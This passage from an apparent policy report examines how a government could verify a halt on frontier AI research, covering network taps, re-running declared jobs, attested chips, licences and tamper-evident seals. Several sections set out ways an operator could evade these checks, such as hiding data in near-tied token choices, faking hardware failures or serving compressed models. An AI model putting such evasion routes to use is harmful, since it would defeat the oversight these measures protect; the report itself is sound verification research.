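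Permitted fine-tuning also complicates this check. In Ko and Zhu's model, power draw cycles more slowly during fine-tuning than during large-scale training, at 0.3 to 0.7 cycles a second, and dips more deeply. But the two frequency ranges overlap, and an operator can change the frequency by changing the batch size. The verifier would do better to compare the meter readings with the declaration. If the log lists a fine-tuning job on one switchboard from Monday to Wednesday, the operator would need to explain a training pattern on another switchboard, or on the same one on Thursday.

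## Recording network traffic and re-running declared jobs

A power meter measures how much electricity the chips use, but it can't show which job they are running. To check that, a verifier can record everything that enters and leaves the cluster, rerun a sample of the declared jobs and compare the results with the record. This is a form of workload attestation, which means proving what job a machine ran. It works even if the operator's chips report false telemetry, because they can't change an output that has already passed through the verifier's equipment.

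Two designs from 2026 cover the main parts. The first, by lead author Naci Cankaya and colleagues, is for the recording device. Cankaya's later draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), describes the whole system, including the re-runs. Cankaya wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit.

### One request, from the cable to the re-run

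Suppose a customer asks a model to repair some code.

1. The request arrives encrypted, and a gateway at the edge of the data centre decrypts it. Between the gateway and the chips sits a network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable. The tap computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of each group of data packets. It does the same with the model's answer on the way out.
2. The hashes travel to the verifier over a separate optical fibre. A glass splitter sends the operator an identical copy, so the operator can confirm that nothing else is leaking out. Both sides note when each hash arrives.
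3. The operator stores the traffic itself and declares which hashes belong to which job. It also logs the model's weights, the software versions, the type of chip and the number of requests that the chips processed together.
4. Weeks later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator feeds the matching traffic into a sealed set of computers inside its own building, which hash it again. If the traffic is missing or the hashes differ, the operator has failed the check.
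5. The sealed computers run the declared model on the recorded request and compare the result with the recorded answer.
6. A short verdict leaves the room, and the customer's text stays inside.

A failed comparison at step 5 is harder to interpret than a wrong hash, because the operator may have lied about the job, logged the wrong software version, or had a machine malfunction. Cankaya wants both sides to agree in advance on how to investigate such cases but does not specify the procedure.

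The recording device must also stop the operator's machines from sending hidden messages through it. A sender can hide data in packet fields whose values it can choose freely, or in the time between packets. The device therefore overwrites those fields with random numbers that both sides help to generate, and releases the packets on a fixed schedule.

### What exists so far

Nobody has built the recording device, but Cankaya and colleagues have simulated it in software at about 39 megabits a second. They estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs serving customers at full speed would send out 40 gigabytes (320 gigabits) a second, about 8,000 times as much. Existing hardware runs much closer to that speed. Other researchers have built devices that clean packet headers at 100 gigabits a second, and stock exchanges use taps at similar speeds. The estimate is also a worst case, because it assumes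 that every token travels in its own 200-byte wrapper.

A year of outgoing traffic would fill 1,260 petabytes of disk, which would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (2026), estimates that taps at the edge of the building would cost less than 0.01% of what the data centre costs. Cankaya aims to keep the cost of the whole system below 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors, and ideally below 1%. The sealed computers that would re-run declared jobs exist only as a design.

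The nearest thing to a full test is a pilot at Amodo. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (Amodo, 2026) says the pilot combines network taps with DiFR, a statistical method for comparing re-run answers with the originals, on a rack of H200s. In August 2026 Amodo's head, writing as tomsmilton, described it in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* as an inference pilot that the firm was still building in Sheffield. Nobody will know how often the combination catches cheating or how much it slows a real service until the pilot runs.

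Another startup, Lucid Computing, has put test instruments on racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team tries to defeat them there and publishes the results, including failures. The head of Amodo estimates that about 15 engineers worldwide work full-time in the whole field and that total spending has been below £15 million.

### Why the same job gives different numbers

Re-running a job is complicated because language models often give different answers to the same input. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites a test in which the same model, given the same question 1,000 times, produced 80 different answers. The software always chose the most probable token, so deliberate randomness was not the cause.

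The cause is rounding. A chip keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers affects the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it there. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A GPU splits each long sum among many small units, and how it does this depends on the chip type, the software and the batch size, which is the number of requests it processes together. The batch size changes from moment to moment with customer traffic.

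The differences are usually very small. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) measured them in software that turns text into lists of numbers for search. Changing the batch size shifted the numbers by about one part in ten million in 32-bit arithmetic and one in ten thousand in 16-bit arithmetic, while repeated runs gave identical results. One 8-bit program's numbers shifted by up to 0.03, because it scales each request according to the others in the batch. In a chatbot, even a very small shift can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen, and every later token then depends on the changed text.

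Numerical differences between runs of the same model generally aren't random. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports that repeated runs on ordinary software gave identical results, down to the last bit, whenever the chip type, software, number format, batch size and division of work among chips stayed the same. Different physical chips of the same type also agreed. The only exceptions were some models in integer formats, whose software added partial sums in whatever order they finished.

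Most of these conditions are fixed while a model is in service. Only the batch size changes, so the operator would have to log one extra whole number per forward pass. The number of other requests in the batch affected the result, but their contents did not.

### Telling noise from a different model

A verifier can deal with the noise either by reproducing the rounding exactly or by measuring how much results differ between machines that run the job as declared, then checking for larger differences.

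DiFR takes the statistical route. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the software normally adds random numbers to the scores before it picks the highest. If the operator logs the seed that generated those random numbers, the verifier can add the same ones. DiFR then measures, for each token, how far the operator's choice falls short of the verifier's:

δ = (ℓ*ᵥ* + *T g*ᵥ) − (ℓ*ₒ* + *T g*ₒ).

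Here ℓ is the logit, *g* is the shared random number and *T* is the temperature, which controls how much randomness is added. The subscript *v* marks the token the verifier would have picked, and *o* marks the one the operator picked. If the two tokens are the same, δ is zero. Rounding noise changes the choice only when two tokens nearly tie, so the resulting δ is small. A different model also picks different tokens where there was no near-tie, which produces larger values of δ.

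The verifier feeds the model the whole recorded answer at once and gets the scores for every position in a single pass, often at three to five times the speed of generating the answer again one token at a time. Each score is based on the recorded tokens before it, so a mismatch at one position doesn't throw off the comparison at later ones.

In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, honest operators and verifiers picked the same token more than 98% of the time. To simulate cheating, they served a version of the model with its weights compressed to 4 bits each. After 300 tokens, DiFR distinguished the compressed model from the honest one almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.999 (1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing). This kind of cheating would be attractive during a halt because a compressed model needs less memory and can often serve the same customers with fewer chips, freeing the rest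 for hidden research.

Smaller changes take more evidence to detect. With Llama 3.1 8B, DiFR needed at most a few thousand tokens to reliably detect each of the four deviations tested, including a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. With a larger Qwen model, the temperature change was hard to detect when the verifier had to accept honest results from both A100s and H200s, because the two chips round differently and this widened the range of normal scores. The problem largely disappeared when the verifier used the same H200 set-up as the operator.

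A second version of DiFR compares compressed samples of the numbers inside the model, and it detected the 4-bit weights after only two tokens. But the operator has to record and send those samples. A match also shows only that the model could have processed the text, since an operator could write any text and then compute matching samples.

Exact reproduction leaves less room for cheating. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips, including the A100 and H100. It reproduced a complete forward pass of a model with 4 billion weights. Cankaya hasn't optimised it for speed, and commercial models are far larger, but only a small sample needs to be re-run. Alternatively, operators could use software that gives the same result for any batch size. One version cut output by about 20%, although the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports that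 its own version reduces it very little.

### How many jobs to re-run

If the verifier re-runs a share *r* of the declared jobs, chosen at random, and *m* of the declarations are false, the chance of picking at least one false declaration is about

1 − (1 − *r*)^*m*.

Suppose a developer declares 10,000 jobs in a month.

| Jobs re-run | Share | Chance of catching at least one of 10 false declarations | Chance of catching a single false declaration |
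|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 10% | 1% |
| 300 | 3% | 26% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 65% | 10% |
| 3,000 | 30% | 97% | 30% |

A lone false declaration is therefore hard to find by sampling. Sampling works better for customer requests because there are so many of them. In Cankaya's example, a fleet of 200,000 GPUs answers 17 billion requests a day. If 0.1% of the records are false, re-running a sample of 3,000 requests, fewer than one in five million, gives a 95% chance of finding a false one.

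The calculation assumes that re-running a job always shows correctly whether its record is true. A statistical test that wrongly flags 1% of true records would raise about 30 false alarms in 3,000 checks. To avoid them, the verifier would have to set a much stricter threshold for flagging a record, examine longer stretches of text or reproduce the original run's rounding exactly.

### Computation that sends little over the network

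Even if every re-run matches, the chips may have done other work that does not appear in the recorded traffic. A training run can read its data at the start and send nothing out for weeks, and a small experiment may need to output only one number.

Cankaya and colleagues therefore try to keep the results inside. An operator could still hide messages in customers' answers by choosing between tokens with nearly equal scores, because a statistical check has to allow for such differences. They estimate that this method could carry about 0.1 bits per token. For a fleet of 200,000 GPUs at full output, that adds up to 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a terabyte of model weights in under three days. Exact re-runs would close most of this channel.

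Even much narrower channels would be enough for small experiments. An operator could send about 1,000 bits a day by faking hardware failures at a normal rate. That is too little to steal a model, but enough to report the results of about 60 experiments a day at 16 bits each. The design also does not limit incoming hidden messages, so instructions for those experiments could arrive disguised as customers' prompts.

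Smaller enclosures would do more to limit large training runs. For inference, Cankaya suggests placing taps around pods of a few hundred accelerators, since a pod can hold a complete copy of a model. A training run spread across many pods would then have to send its gradients through the taps. Training the successor model of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP from the earlier examples inside one pod of 300 H100s would take about 19 months, but an eight-chip experiment would easily fit in a pod.

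The verifier can also estimate how much time the declared jobs left over. Exact re-runs confirm the batch sizes and software, which lets the verifier calculate how long the work should have taken. They also tighten the limits that a power reading sets. The calculation still leaves an unexplained remainder, as in the compute ledger.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* indicates how small that remainder would have to be. It suggests checks that account for more than 95% of a cluster's computation, leaving a developer no more than 5% for secretly generating reinforcement learning attempts. Another option is to limit the hidden channel in the outputs to less than 0.01% of capacity. Cankaya and colleagues use an estimate that allows up to 0.5%, fifty times as much. The essay concludes that developers could probably work around today's prototypes, but that stricter measures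 could gain at least a year if governments imposed them early enough.

### Wiping the memory

An operator could pause undeclared work, such as a hidden training run, during an inspection, keep the intermediate results in memory and resume afterwards. A proof of secure erasure would overwrite those results. The machine fills its whole memory with values computed from the verifier's random number, as in the memory test for idle chips described earlier, but here using a long series of hashes. It must then return randomly chosen values faster than it could recompute them.

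Amodo's *Memory Wipes* describes first tests of this on H200 hardware. Amodo assumed a limit of one millisecond, in which the main processor could compute about 40,900 hashes. It requested only values that would take at least 65,536 hashes to rebuild, so the processor could not rebuild them in time. All of the system's memory has to be full at the same moment, or the operator could move data from one device to another before the wipe.

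Amodo estimates from these tests that wiping one tray of a newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes, not counting its disks. With disks it could take more than 24 hours. Amodo's test disk was advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second but averaged about 160 over a full terabyte. Some memory has to be left unwiped, because the machine needs its drivers and a minimal operating system to perform the wipe. Amodo expects to reduce this to less than one gigabyte. It has not yet worked out how to wipe network switches, which also have memory.

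The essay on slowing AI training proposes wipes every few minutes, so that new versions of a model would be erased before anyone could copy them to the inference servers. Amodo's method is far too slow for that, and customers would lose service during each wipe. Occasional wipes are more realistic. Inspectors could use one at the start of a halt or before recording the power signature of a declared job.

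### Re-running training

Re-running an entire training job takes as much compute as the original, so the verifier has to check parts of it. In proof-of-learning, the family of methods behind Shavit's transcript check, the verifier repeats short stretches of training between saved copies of the weights. Besides the weak points described earlier, rounding is a difficulty because small differences can grow as each update builds on the last.

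*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) describes a method for a verifier that lacks the computers to repeat a job itself. The verifier gives the job to several outside companies, and a referee settles any disagreement between their results. The verifier gets the correct result as long as at least one company is honest. The method controls the order of the arithmetic so that honest results match exactly across different GPUs.

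Recording training traffic is also harder than recording inference traffic. The verifier must either enclose the whole training cluster or tap the links on which chips exchange gradients and save copies of the weights. Those links are so fast that Cankaya expects taps to record only random samples. This would be a severe problem for a treaty that allowed large training runs under conditions. It matters less under a halt, which permits no training of successor models. The remaining training jobs are mostly maintenance fine-tuning, and the verifier would have enough compute to repeat many of them in full.

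### Keeping weights and customers' data secret

The operator will not want a government to copy its weights, and customers will not want the government to read their conversations. Hashes hide the text unless it is very short. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that someone with one specialised chip could recover a meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month by hashing every plausible guess. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each packet or hashing many packets together.

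During a re-run, the weights and text have to be readable somewhere. Cankaya proposes at least three small clusters inside the operator's building, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All of them run the same calculation, and no verdict leaves unless their results agree. A small, simple computer controls the AI chips in each cluster and never sends them the recorded answer, so a compromised chip couldn't copy it.

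These precautions are meant for rival states. A government checking a company under its own law would probably need only one set of its own computers, kept in a guarded room at the developer's site, and criminal penalties for any official who removes data. This would be much cheaper and quicker to set up.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Zero-knowledge proofs may one day make the sealed room unnecessary by letting the operator convince the verifier that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the model's weights. The obstacle is the extra computation. Cankaya cites zkLLM, which needed 803 seconds on an A100 to prove one forward pass over 2,048 tokens for a model with 13 billion weights. At 40% of its peak speed, the same chip could run that pass in less than half a second, so the proof takes nearly 2,000 times as long. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic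 Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) call the computational overhead of existing systems prohibitive and are working on lighter ones.

Sampling makes the burden of producing proofs look more manageable. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer, but that assumes a separate proof for every token. Cankaya would check the whole answer in one pass. If a fleet of 200,000 GPUs used 100 of them to make proofs, it could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests were false.

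However, these proofs use whole numbers, while GPUs round fractions, so a proof covers a slightly different calculation from the one that ran. Nobody has yet shown how to reproduce a GPU's rounding inside a proof. The figures also come from inference on a model much smaller than today's best, and training adds backward passes and updates over billions of examples. For now, re-running the job takes much less computation than proving it.

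### What a match proves

A match between the re-run and the recorded traffic proves that the declared job ran, but someone still has to decide whether the halt allowed it. For example, if an operator truthfully declares that an agent spent the night designing a better training algorithm, the re-run will match even if that work was forbidden research.

| Job | What recording and re-running can establish |
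|---|---|
| 1. Successor training | Hard to hide if every pod has its own taps; possible but very slow inside one pod |
| 2. Post-training | Can confirm a declared run by repeating parts of it; a small hidden run could fit inside one pod |
| 3. Small experiments | Can confirm declared ones; hidden ones need few chips and send out very little |
| 4. Agents' research | Can confirm which model ran and preserve its text, but not decide whether the work was allowed |
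| 5. Customer inference | Can confirm that the declared model gave the recorded answers |
| 6. Safety work and maintenance | Can confirm the code, data and resulting weights, but not the purpose |

The method helps most with jobs 4 and 5, which an inspector cannot tell apart using a power meter or a ledger that relies on the operator's labels. The recorded traffic contains the prompts and answers, so the inspector can read what the model was doing. If a developer ran its research agents through a friendly customer's account, the log would list them as customer inference, but the recorded traffic would still contain their instructions.

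## Chips that sign reports of their work or refuse unlicensed work

Network taps and re-runs give a verifier evidence that the operator's chips cannot alter, but someone has to install the equipment. The chips could supply some evidence themselves. If each accelerator signed a statement of the software it was running, with a key the operator could not copy, the operator could no longer invent readings as it can with today's unsigned telemetry. Chip makers could also build accelerators that stop working without a current licence.

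Developers already own chips that can sign reports of their work, but most of the built-in limits exist only as designs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. A mechanism is "currently deployable" if at least a working prototype exists, "near-term" if engineers could build it without new research, "requires R&D" if it is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" if nobody has a clear plan for building it.

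### How a chip signs a report

Attestation depends on digital signatures. The chip holds a secret key, and its maker vouches for a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can confirm that a message came from that chip and that nobody has changed it since, but producing the signature takes the secret key. On an Nvidia GPU the process has four steps:

1. Nvidia fuses a secret key into the GPU at the factory and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
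2. At start-up, the GPU checks that Nvidia signed its firmware. It also hashes the firmware and certain settings, and stores these hashes, called measurements, where later software cannot change them.
3. The verifier sends a fresh random number. The GPU adds it to the measurements and signs the whole report, so the operator cannot pass off last week's report as today's.
4. The verifier checks the certificate, the signature and the random number, then compares the measurements with the values expected for approved versions. If even one byte of the firmware differs, the hashes will not match.

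Nvidia developed report signing for confidential computing, a feature that first appeared on the H100. A bank that rents GPUs may not want the cloud company to see its data. In confidential mode, the GPU exchanges encrypted data with a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of the server's main processor that even the machine's administrator cannot read. The bank asks for a signed report before it sends anything.

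The report therefore gives the information a bank would want, which is the chip's identity, its firmware and driver versions, and its security settings. It doesn't identify the model or the job, or give the amount of computation. An H100 training a successor model and an H100 serving customers produce equivalent reports if their firmware and settings are the same.

Confidential mode can hinder verification. It stops the cloud company from looking at its customer's work, and that company would otherwise be the most useful independent witness for a developer that rents its chips. Nvidia also disables the H100's performance counters in this mode because an attacker could use them to infer secrets.

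### Attesting "this model, inference only"

To prove that a chip is only running a particular model, the operator would have to extend the chain of hashes from the firmware up to the model's weights. That takes extra software on the server's main processor:

1. The TEE hashes the operating system and the serving program before they start.
2. The serving program hashes the weights as it loads them. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 200 GB. A processor core that hashes 2 GB a second would need 100 seconds, once per start.
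3. The program then locks itself. It accepts no new code, never changes the weights and sends out nothing except answers.
4. The TEE signs these hashes together with the GPU's own report and the verifier's random number.

A hash identifies the program that is running but doesn't show what it can do, so inspectors would first have to read the source code, satisfy themselves that it can't train a model, compile it and record the hash. A government that can demand the code under its own law could do this fairly easily. Unlike an ordinary inspection, the check continues after the inspectors leave.

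The third step is the hardest because developers serve their models with large, general-purpose software that can run almost any calculation, and they update it often. Each update changes the hash and needs a new review, even if it is an urgent repair at night. The hash also has to cover any small sets of added weights, such as those from LoRA training, or the operator could change the model's behaviour without changing the main weights file.

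The same program could also count tokens and include the total in the signed report. The verifier could then multiply that total by 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token for this model, which would give a better figure for customer inference than the ledger's assumption about typical utilisation.

A chip that sends no report might be broken, switched off or training a model. A chip that passes a check could also restart with different software an hour later. The verifier would need a complete list of chips and would have to request reports frequently, and the law would have to treat an unexplained gap in reports as a possible breach.

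Attested serving software would rule out jobs 1 to 3 (successor training, post-training and small experiments) on the chips it covers. It would not rule out job 4, because research agents can use the same program and weights as customers. The hash of the weights could still help enforce a list of approved models. Permitted fine-tuning would need a second approved program on chips set aside for it, and that program could also be used for forbidden post-training.

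Ansari rates this kind of workload attestation as requiring R&D on AI accelerators. One reason is that the mode did not support jobs spanning several GPUs when a 2024 design study examined it. Nvidia designed its newer Blackwell chips to support jobs across several GPUs in one server, but attesting a job across thousands of GPUs is a much larger task.

Physical security is a more basic problem. In 2025, academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat such protections on Intel and AMD processors using inexpensive equipment. The two companies replied that their products are not designed to stop physical attacks. That is reasonable for a bank worried about a curious administrator, but under a halt, those with physical access are often the ones under suspicion.

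A chip's signed report is most useful when the operator can't easily open the machines unobserved. If the machines are at an independent cloud company, the developer would need that company's help to tamper with them. If they are in the developer's own building, the verifier would want seals and cameras, or another check that doesn't depend on the chip.

### Five features for future chips

A chip maker that wanted to help enforce a halt could build circuits to support enforcement into its next design. The table lists five proposals with Ansari's ratings and uses the job numbers from the first section.

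| Feature | Jobs it could block | Permitted work it could hurt | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meter with signed totals | None, but it exposes work on chips declared idle | Little, unless the meter also enforces a cap | Requires R&D |
| Licence that expires | Every job on a chip without a licence | Customer service and safety work on the same chip | Requires R&D |
| Limit on links between chips | Job 1 and the largest cases of job 2 | Serving very large models, and scientific simulations | Speculative in the chip, near-term in outside equipment |
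| Location check | None, but it finds chips that have moved | None, unless a failed check disables the chip | Near-term in software, requires R&D in hardware |
| FlexHEG, a secure processor that applies rules | Jobs 1 to 3, with a suitable rule | Safety experiments that need new code | Requires R&D |

None of the five separates agents' research from customer service.

### Meters

An on-chip meter keeps a running total of the chip's operations. The chip signs the total at the start and end of a month, and the difference is the month's work. A reliable meter would replace the compute ledger's estimate of utilisation with a count.

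The verifier would still have to estimate how many operations the declared jobs should have needed, and repeated and discarded calculations make that estimate uncertain. A small experiment is therefore easier to detect on idle chips than on busy ones. If the operator ran an experiment of 10²¹ FLOP on eight chips declared idle, each chip's meter would rise by more than 10²⁰ FLOP when it should hardly have moved. If the operator could spread the same experiment over 1,000 chips that were busy serving customers, it would add only about 42 minutes of work to each chip in a month, or 0.1% of the month.

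Ansari compares three ways to build a meter. The cheapest is to adapt the H100's existing counters for operations, instructions and data traffic. Nvidia designed those counters to help find software faults, and firmware can access them, so they would offer the least protection against a dishonest operator.

Another design, by the researcher James Petrie, spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block has its own allowance of computation, which falls as the chip works. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, but no single enclosure protects them. The remaining option puts the meter in a separate processor inside a sealed enclosure, as FlexHEG does.

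Ansari would use the adapted counters for near-term domestic regulation where cloud providers cooperate, and reserve the sealed processor for international agreements. This division is sensible for rented chips, but it fits less well when a developer runs its own clusters, because the developer then controls the firmware through which the verifier would read the counters.

### Licences that expire

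With offline licensing, a chip works at full speed only while it holds a valid licence. The chip needs no permanent connection to the regulator, because staff can carry the licence into the building as a small file. In Petrie's design, each security block generates a random number, and the regulator signs a licence that includes it. The block checks the signature against a public key built into the circuit and adds to its allowance. A licence cannot be reused because the random number changes.

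When the allowance runs out, Petrie's blocks disrupt the chip's logic so that it stops working. A scheme described by the research organisation RAND would instead cut the chip's performance to 1% of its normal level. RAND compared this with Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features for customers who pay, so a mild form of the idea is already in commercial use.

A cluster of 100,000 unlicensed chips slowed to 1% of full speed would still have the capacity of 1,000 chips at full speed. If the work divided well among the slowed chips, that would be enough for about 1,000 experiments a month of 10²¹ FLOP each. Stopping unlicensed chips completely would prevent this, but it would also make any error in the licensing system more damaging.

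Licences suit a complete shutdown better than a halt to internal research, because a licence covers a chip whatever job it runs. A government could license only as many chips as are needed to serve customers and do safety work, which would shrink the capacity available for anything else. It could also renew a chip's licence only if the chip had sent attested reports that it was running approved software. An operator that stopped sending reports would then lose the use of the chip.

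With 30-day licences, an order to stop might take a month to reach every chip. Daily licences would stop the chips sooner, but a failure at the regulator's office could take a service with millions of users offline the next morning. A government with inspectors on site doesn't need the hardware to act that quickly, so it could choose 30-day licences and issue the order on paper.

### Limits on the links between chips

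Large training runs need fast connections among many chips, whereas serving a model needs them only within the group that holds one copy. Limiting connection speeds between groups could therefore hinder large training runs while still allowing models to be served. One proposal, which began with a request for comment by the US Commerce Department, would let chips communicate quickly within an approved pod but keep their communication with chips outside it below 1 GB a second.

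The limit on traffic leaving a pod is generous for serving customers. The estimate in the previous section was 40 GB a second of outgoing traffic for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, or 0.0004 GB a second for each chip. The limit constrains training more, and how much depends on the size of the pod.

Serving a model with 100 billion weights takes about 200 GB of memory for the weights, which fits in a pod of eight H100s with 640 GB. Training it at 16 bytes per weight takes about 1,600 GB, so a single copy would have to be split across several pods, with constant traffic between them. An eight-chip pod would therefore allow the model to be served but severely slow its training.

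A pod of 32 chips has enough memory to train the model, but to pool its gradients with other pods, it would have to send out at least 200 GB after each step. With a limit of 1 GB a second per chip, that would take more than six seconds, while the rest of the step might take about one. A pod of 256 chips could finish the exchange in less than a second. Developers of the largest models need big pods to serve them, so a limit that lets them serve their customers may also let them train.

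Operators can also pool gradients less often. If the 32-chip pods exchanged weight changes every 100 steps, as in methods like DiLoCo, the delay would fall to less than a tenth of a second per step. Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. No published analysis has found a limit that would prevent frontier training without harming other high-performance computing. Such a limit also would not affect agents' research or small experiments that fit inside a pod.

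The limit could also be placed outside the accelerator. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) include network cards and switches among the hardware that could help. They suggest encrypting the connections between components, which could show which chips belong to a cluster and, if the law required it, cap their number. The report grew out of an August 2024 workshop with specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy.

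For a halt at one developer, limits in the network equipment look like the better option. Inspectors could set the switches, seal them and check them again later, without waiting for a new generation of chips. The main drawback is that the limits would slow legitimate work that crosses pods. Some services process prompts on one group of chips and generate answers on another, so a slow link between the groups would delay every reply.

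### Location checks and the bills in Congress

A chip can show roughly where it is by answering a signed question quickly. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends it a random number and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light,

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2.

A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 km of the landmark. Cables carry signals at about two-thirds the speed of light, so the true distance is probably under 1,000 km. Several landmarks narrow the area further. An operator can add a delay, which makes the chip look further away, but cannot make the signal arrive early. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

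This precision is enough to distinguish Virginia from Singapore, but not two neighbouring data centres. Under a halt, a location check would mainly support the chip inventory. It could reveal that registered chips had been moved abroad, or confirm that chips a developer rents overseas are in the location specified in its contract. It would not show what job a chip is running.

Location checks are the feature closest to wide use, because the United States wants to stop chip smuggling to China. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that rent out its GPUs) outside the US to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Customers use the software to verify the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits. The software estimates location from server telemetry and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging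 Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's worldwide count. The new requirement should raise that share. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, Bloomberg described the overhaul as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls. Nvidia announced the overhaul a day before Congress questioned its chief executive, after reports that its most advanced chips had reached China.

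The main bill on the subject, the Chip Security Act, was not yet law on 3 December 2026. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) lists location trackers among several measures that Congress might add to the annual defence bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, gave up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of these measures would pass.

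The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March would require exported chips, within a year of enactment, to have a mechanism for verifying whether anyone had diverted them illegally (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The mechanism could be software on the chip or periodic audits at the buyer's site. Companies would have to report signs of tampering. The Commerce Department would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, so these might not be compulsory until four years after enactment.

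Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so a smuggler could move evidence before the inspectors arrive. The same objection would apply to audits under a halt. A bigger limitation is that the bill covers only chips exported to or transferred within foreign countries, so it would not cover a developer's clusters in Texas. The bill would help with a halt mostly by making it harder to continue the research on rented chips abroad, and by getting chip makers used to maintaining such software.

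An earlier plan went further than the March text, which concentrates on detecting diversion. In May 2025 Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, wanted rules to prevent chips from starting up without an export licence. A similar requirement for domestic chips would come close to the offline licensing described above.

### A secure processor beside the chip

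The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, is the most ambitious of the five designs. Petrie and colleagues would place a second, much smaller processor beside the AI chip, inside an enclosure that detects tampering. All instructions and data to or from the AI chip would pass through this "guarantee processor". It could count operations, record hashes of the training data, sign reports and block anything that broke its rules. If someone opened the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses.

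To enforce a halt, the government might approve a rule that lets the chip run only programs on a signed list. The list would include inference software and specific fine-tuning jobs for maintenance, with each job limited to a stated amount of computation. The processor would block both a training run for a successor model and an eight-chip experiment, because their programs would not be on the list. FlexHEG is therefore the only one of the five designs that could block small experiments while leaving the same chips available to customers.

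Signed reports could also support a claim that a chip was not used for training. If the chip recorded every operation, and the permitted jobs explained the full count, no computation would be left over.

A list of approved programs would hinder safety research. Researchers who study the inner workings of models write new code every day, and much of it computes gradients, as training does. They might wait days for approval of a ten-minute test. The government could leave some chips unrestricted for them, but it would then have to check those chips by other means.

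The guarantee processor could also slow down everything else, since all the AI chip's traffic has to pass through it. Ansari notes that nobody has published an answer to this engineering question. Ansari also notes that a single secure processor is easier to protect than thousands of blocks but creates a single point of failure. Petrie and colleagues are "confident that some variant of this proposal is technically feasible". They expect early versions to compromise on security and support only simpler rules, and they think strong physical protection could take several years.

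### Eight years, and the chips already installed

For full on-chip metering, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for leading chip firms to develop the technology, then another 4 years before enough of the new chips are in use. At a total of 5.5 to 8 years, a programme begun in December 2026 would be ready between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari applies the same range to hardware-embedded enforcement, and warns that the opportunity may close because the plan depends on a few companies continuing to make nearly all advanced chips.

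Because hardware changes take so long to reach production, O'Gara and colleagues argue that researchers can't wait until a government decides it needs them. They want engineers to develop a set of tools now that governments and developers can later choose whether to use. They add that some mechanisms may need no new hardware, because firmware or driver updates can build on features that chips already have, such as the signature check at start-up.

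Building limits into new chips would not restrict the chips developers already have. If 99% of a developer's 100,000 accelerators had perfect built-in limits, the other 1,000 could still run more than 100 eight-chip experiments at once. A law could require developers to retire or seal their older chips, but at a large company these would be worth billions of dollars and would be serving customers. Monitoring older chips through their power supply and network connections until they wear out is more realistic.

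A halt that applied only to Nvidia's chips would also leave a gap, because developers use large numbers of AI accelerators designed by Google and Amazon. Each design would need its own trustworthy meter or secure processor. Attestation has the same weakness today, because a verifier that can check Nvidia's signatures learns nothing about Google's chips.

### Seals that show damage

A tamper-proof chip would resist any attack, while an attack on a tamper-evident chip might succeed but would leave a trace that inspectors could find. Ansari distinguishes between commercial companies, well-funded groups and states as possible attackers, and argues that tamper evidence is the right standard. The model is the IAEA, whose seals and cameras don't physically stop a country from diverting nuclear material but make it hard to do so undetected.

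The argument seems strong for a domestic halt. No one can promise that a chip will withstand attacks by every laboratory for years, and waiting for such a chip could delay any system indefinitely. If a US company broke a seal, inspectors could seize the machine and prosecutors could use the broken seal as evidence. If inspectors came every few weeks, the company would gain at most a few weeks of research from the opened chip.

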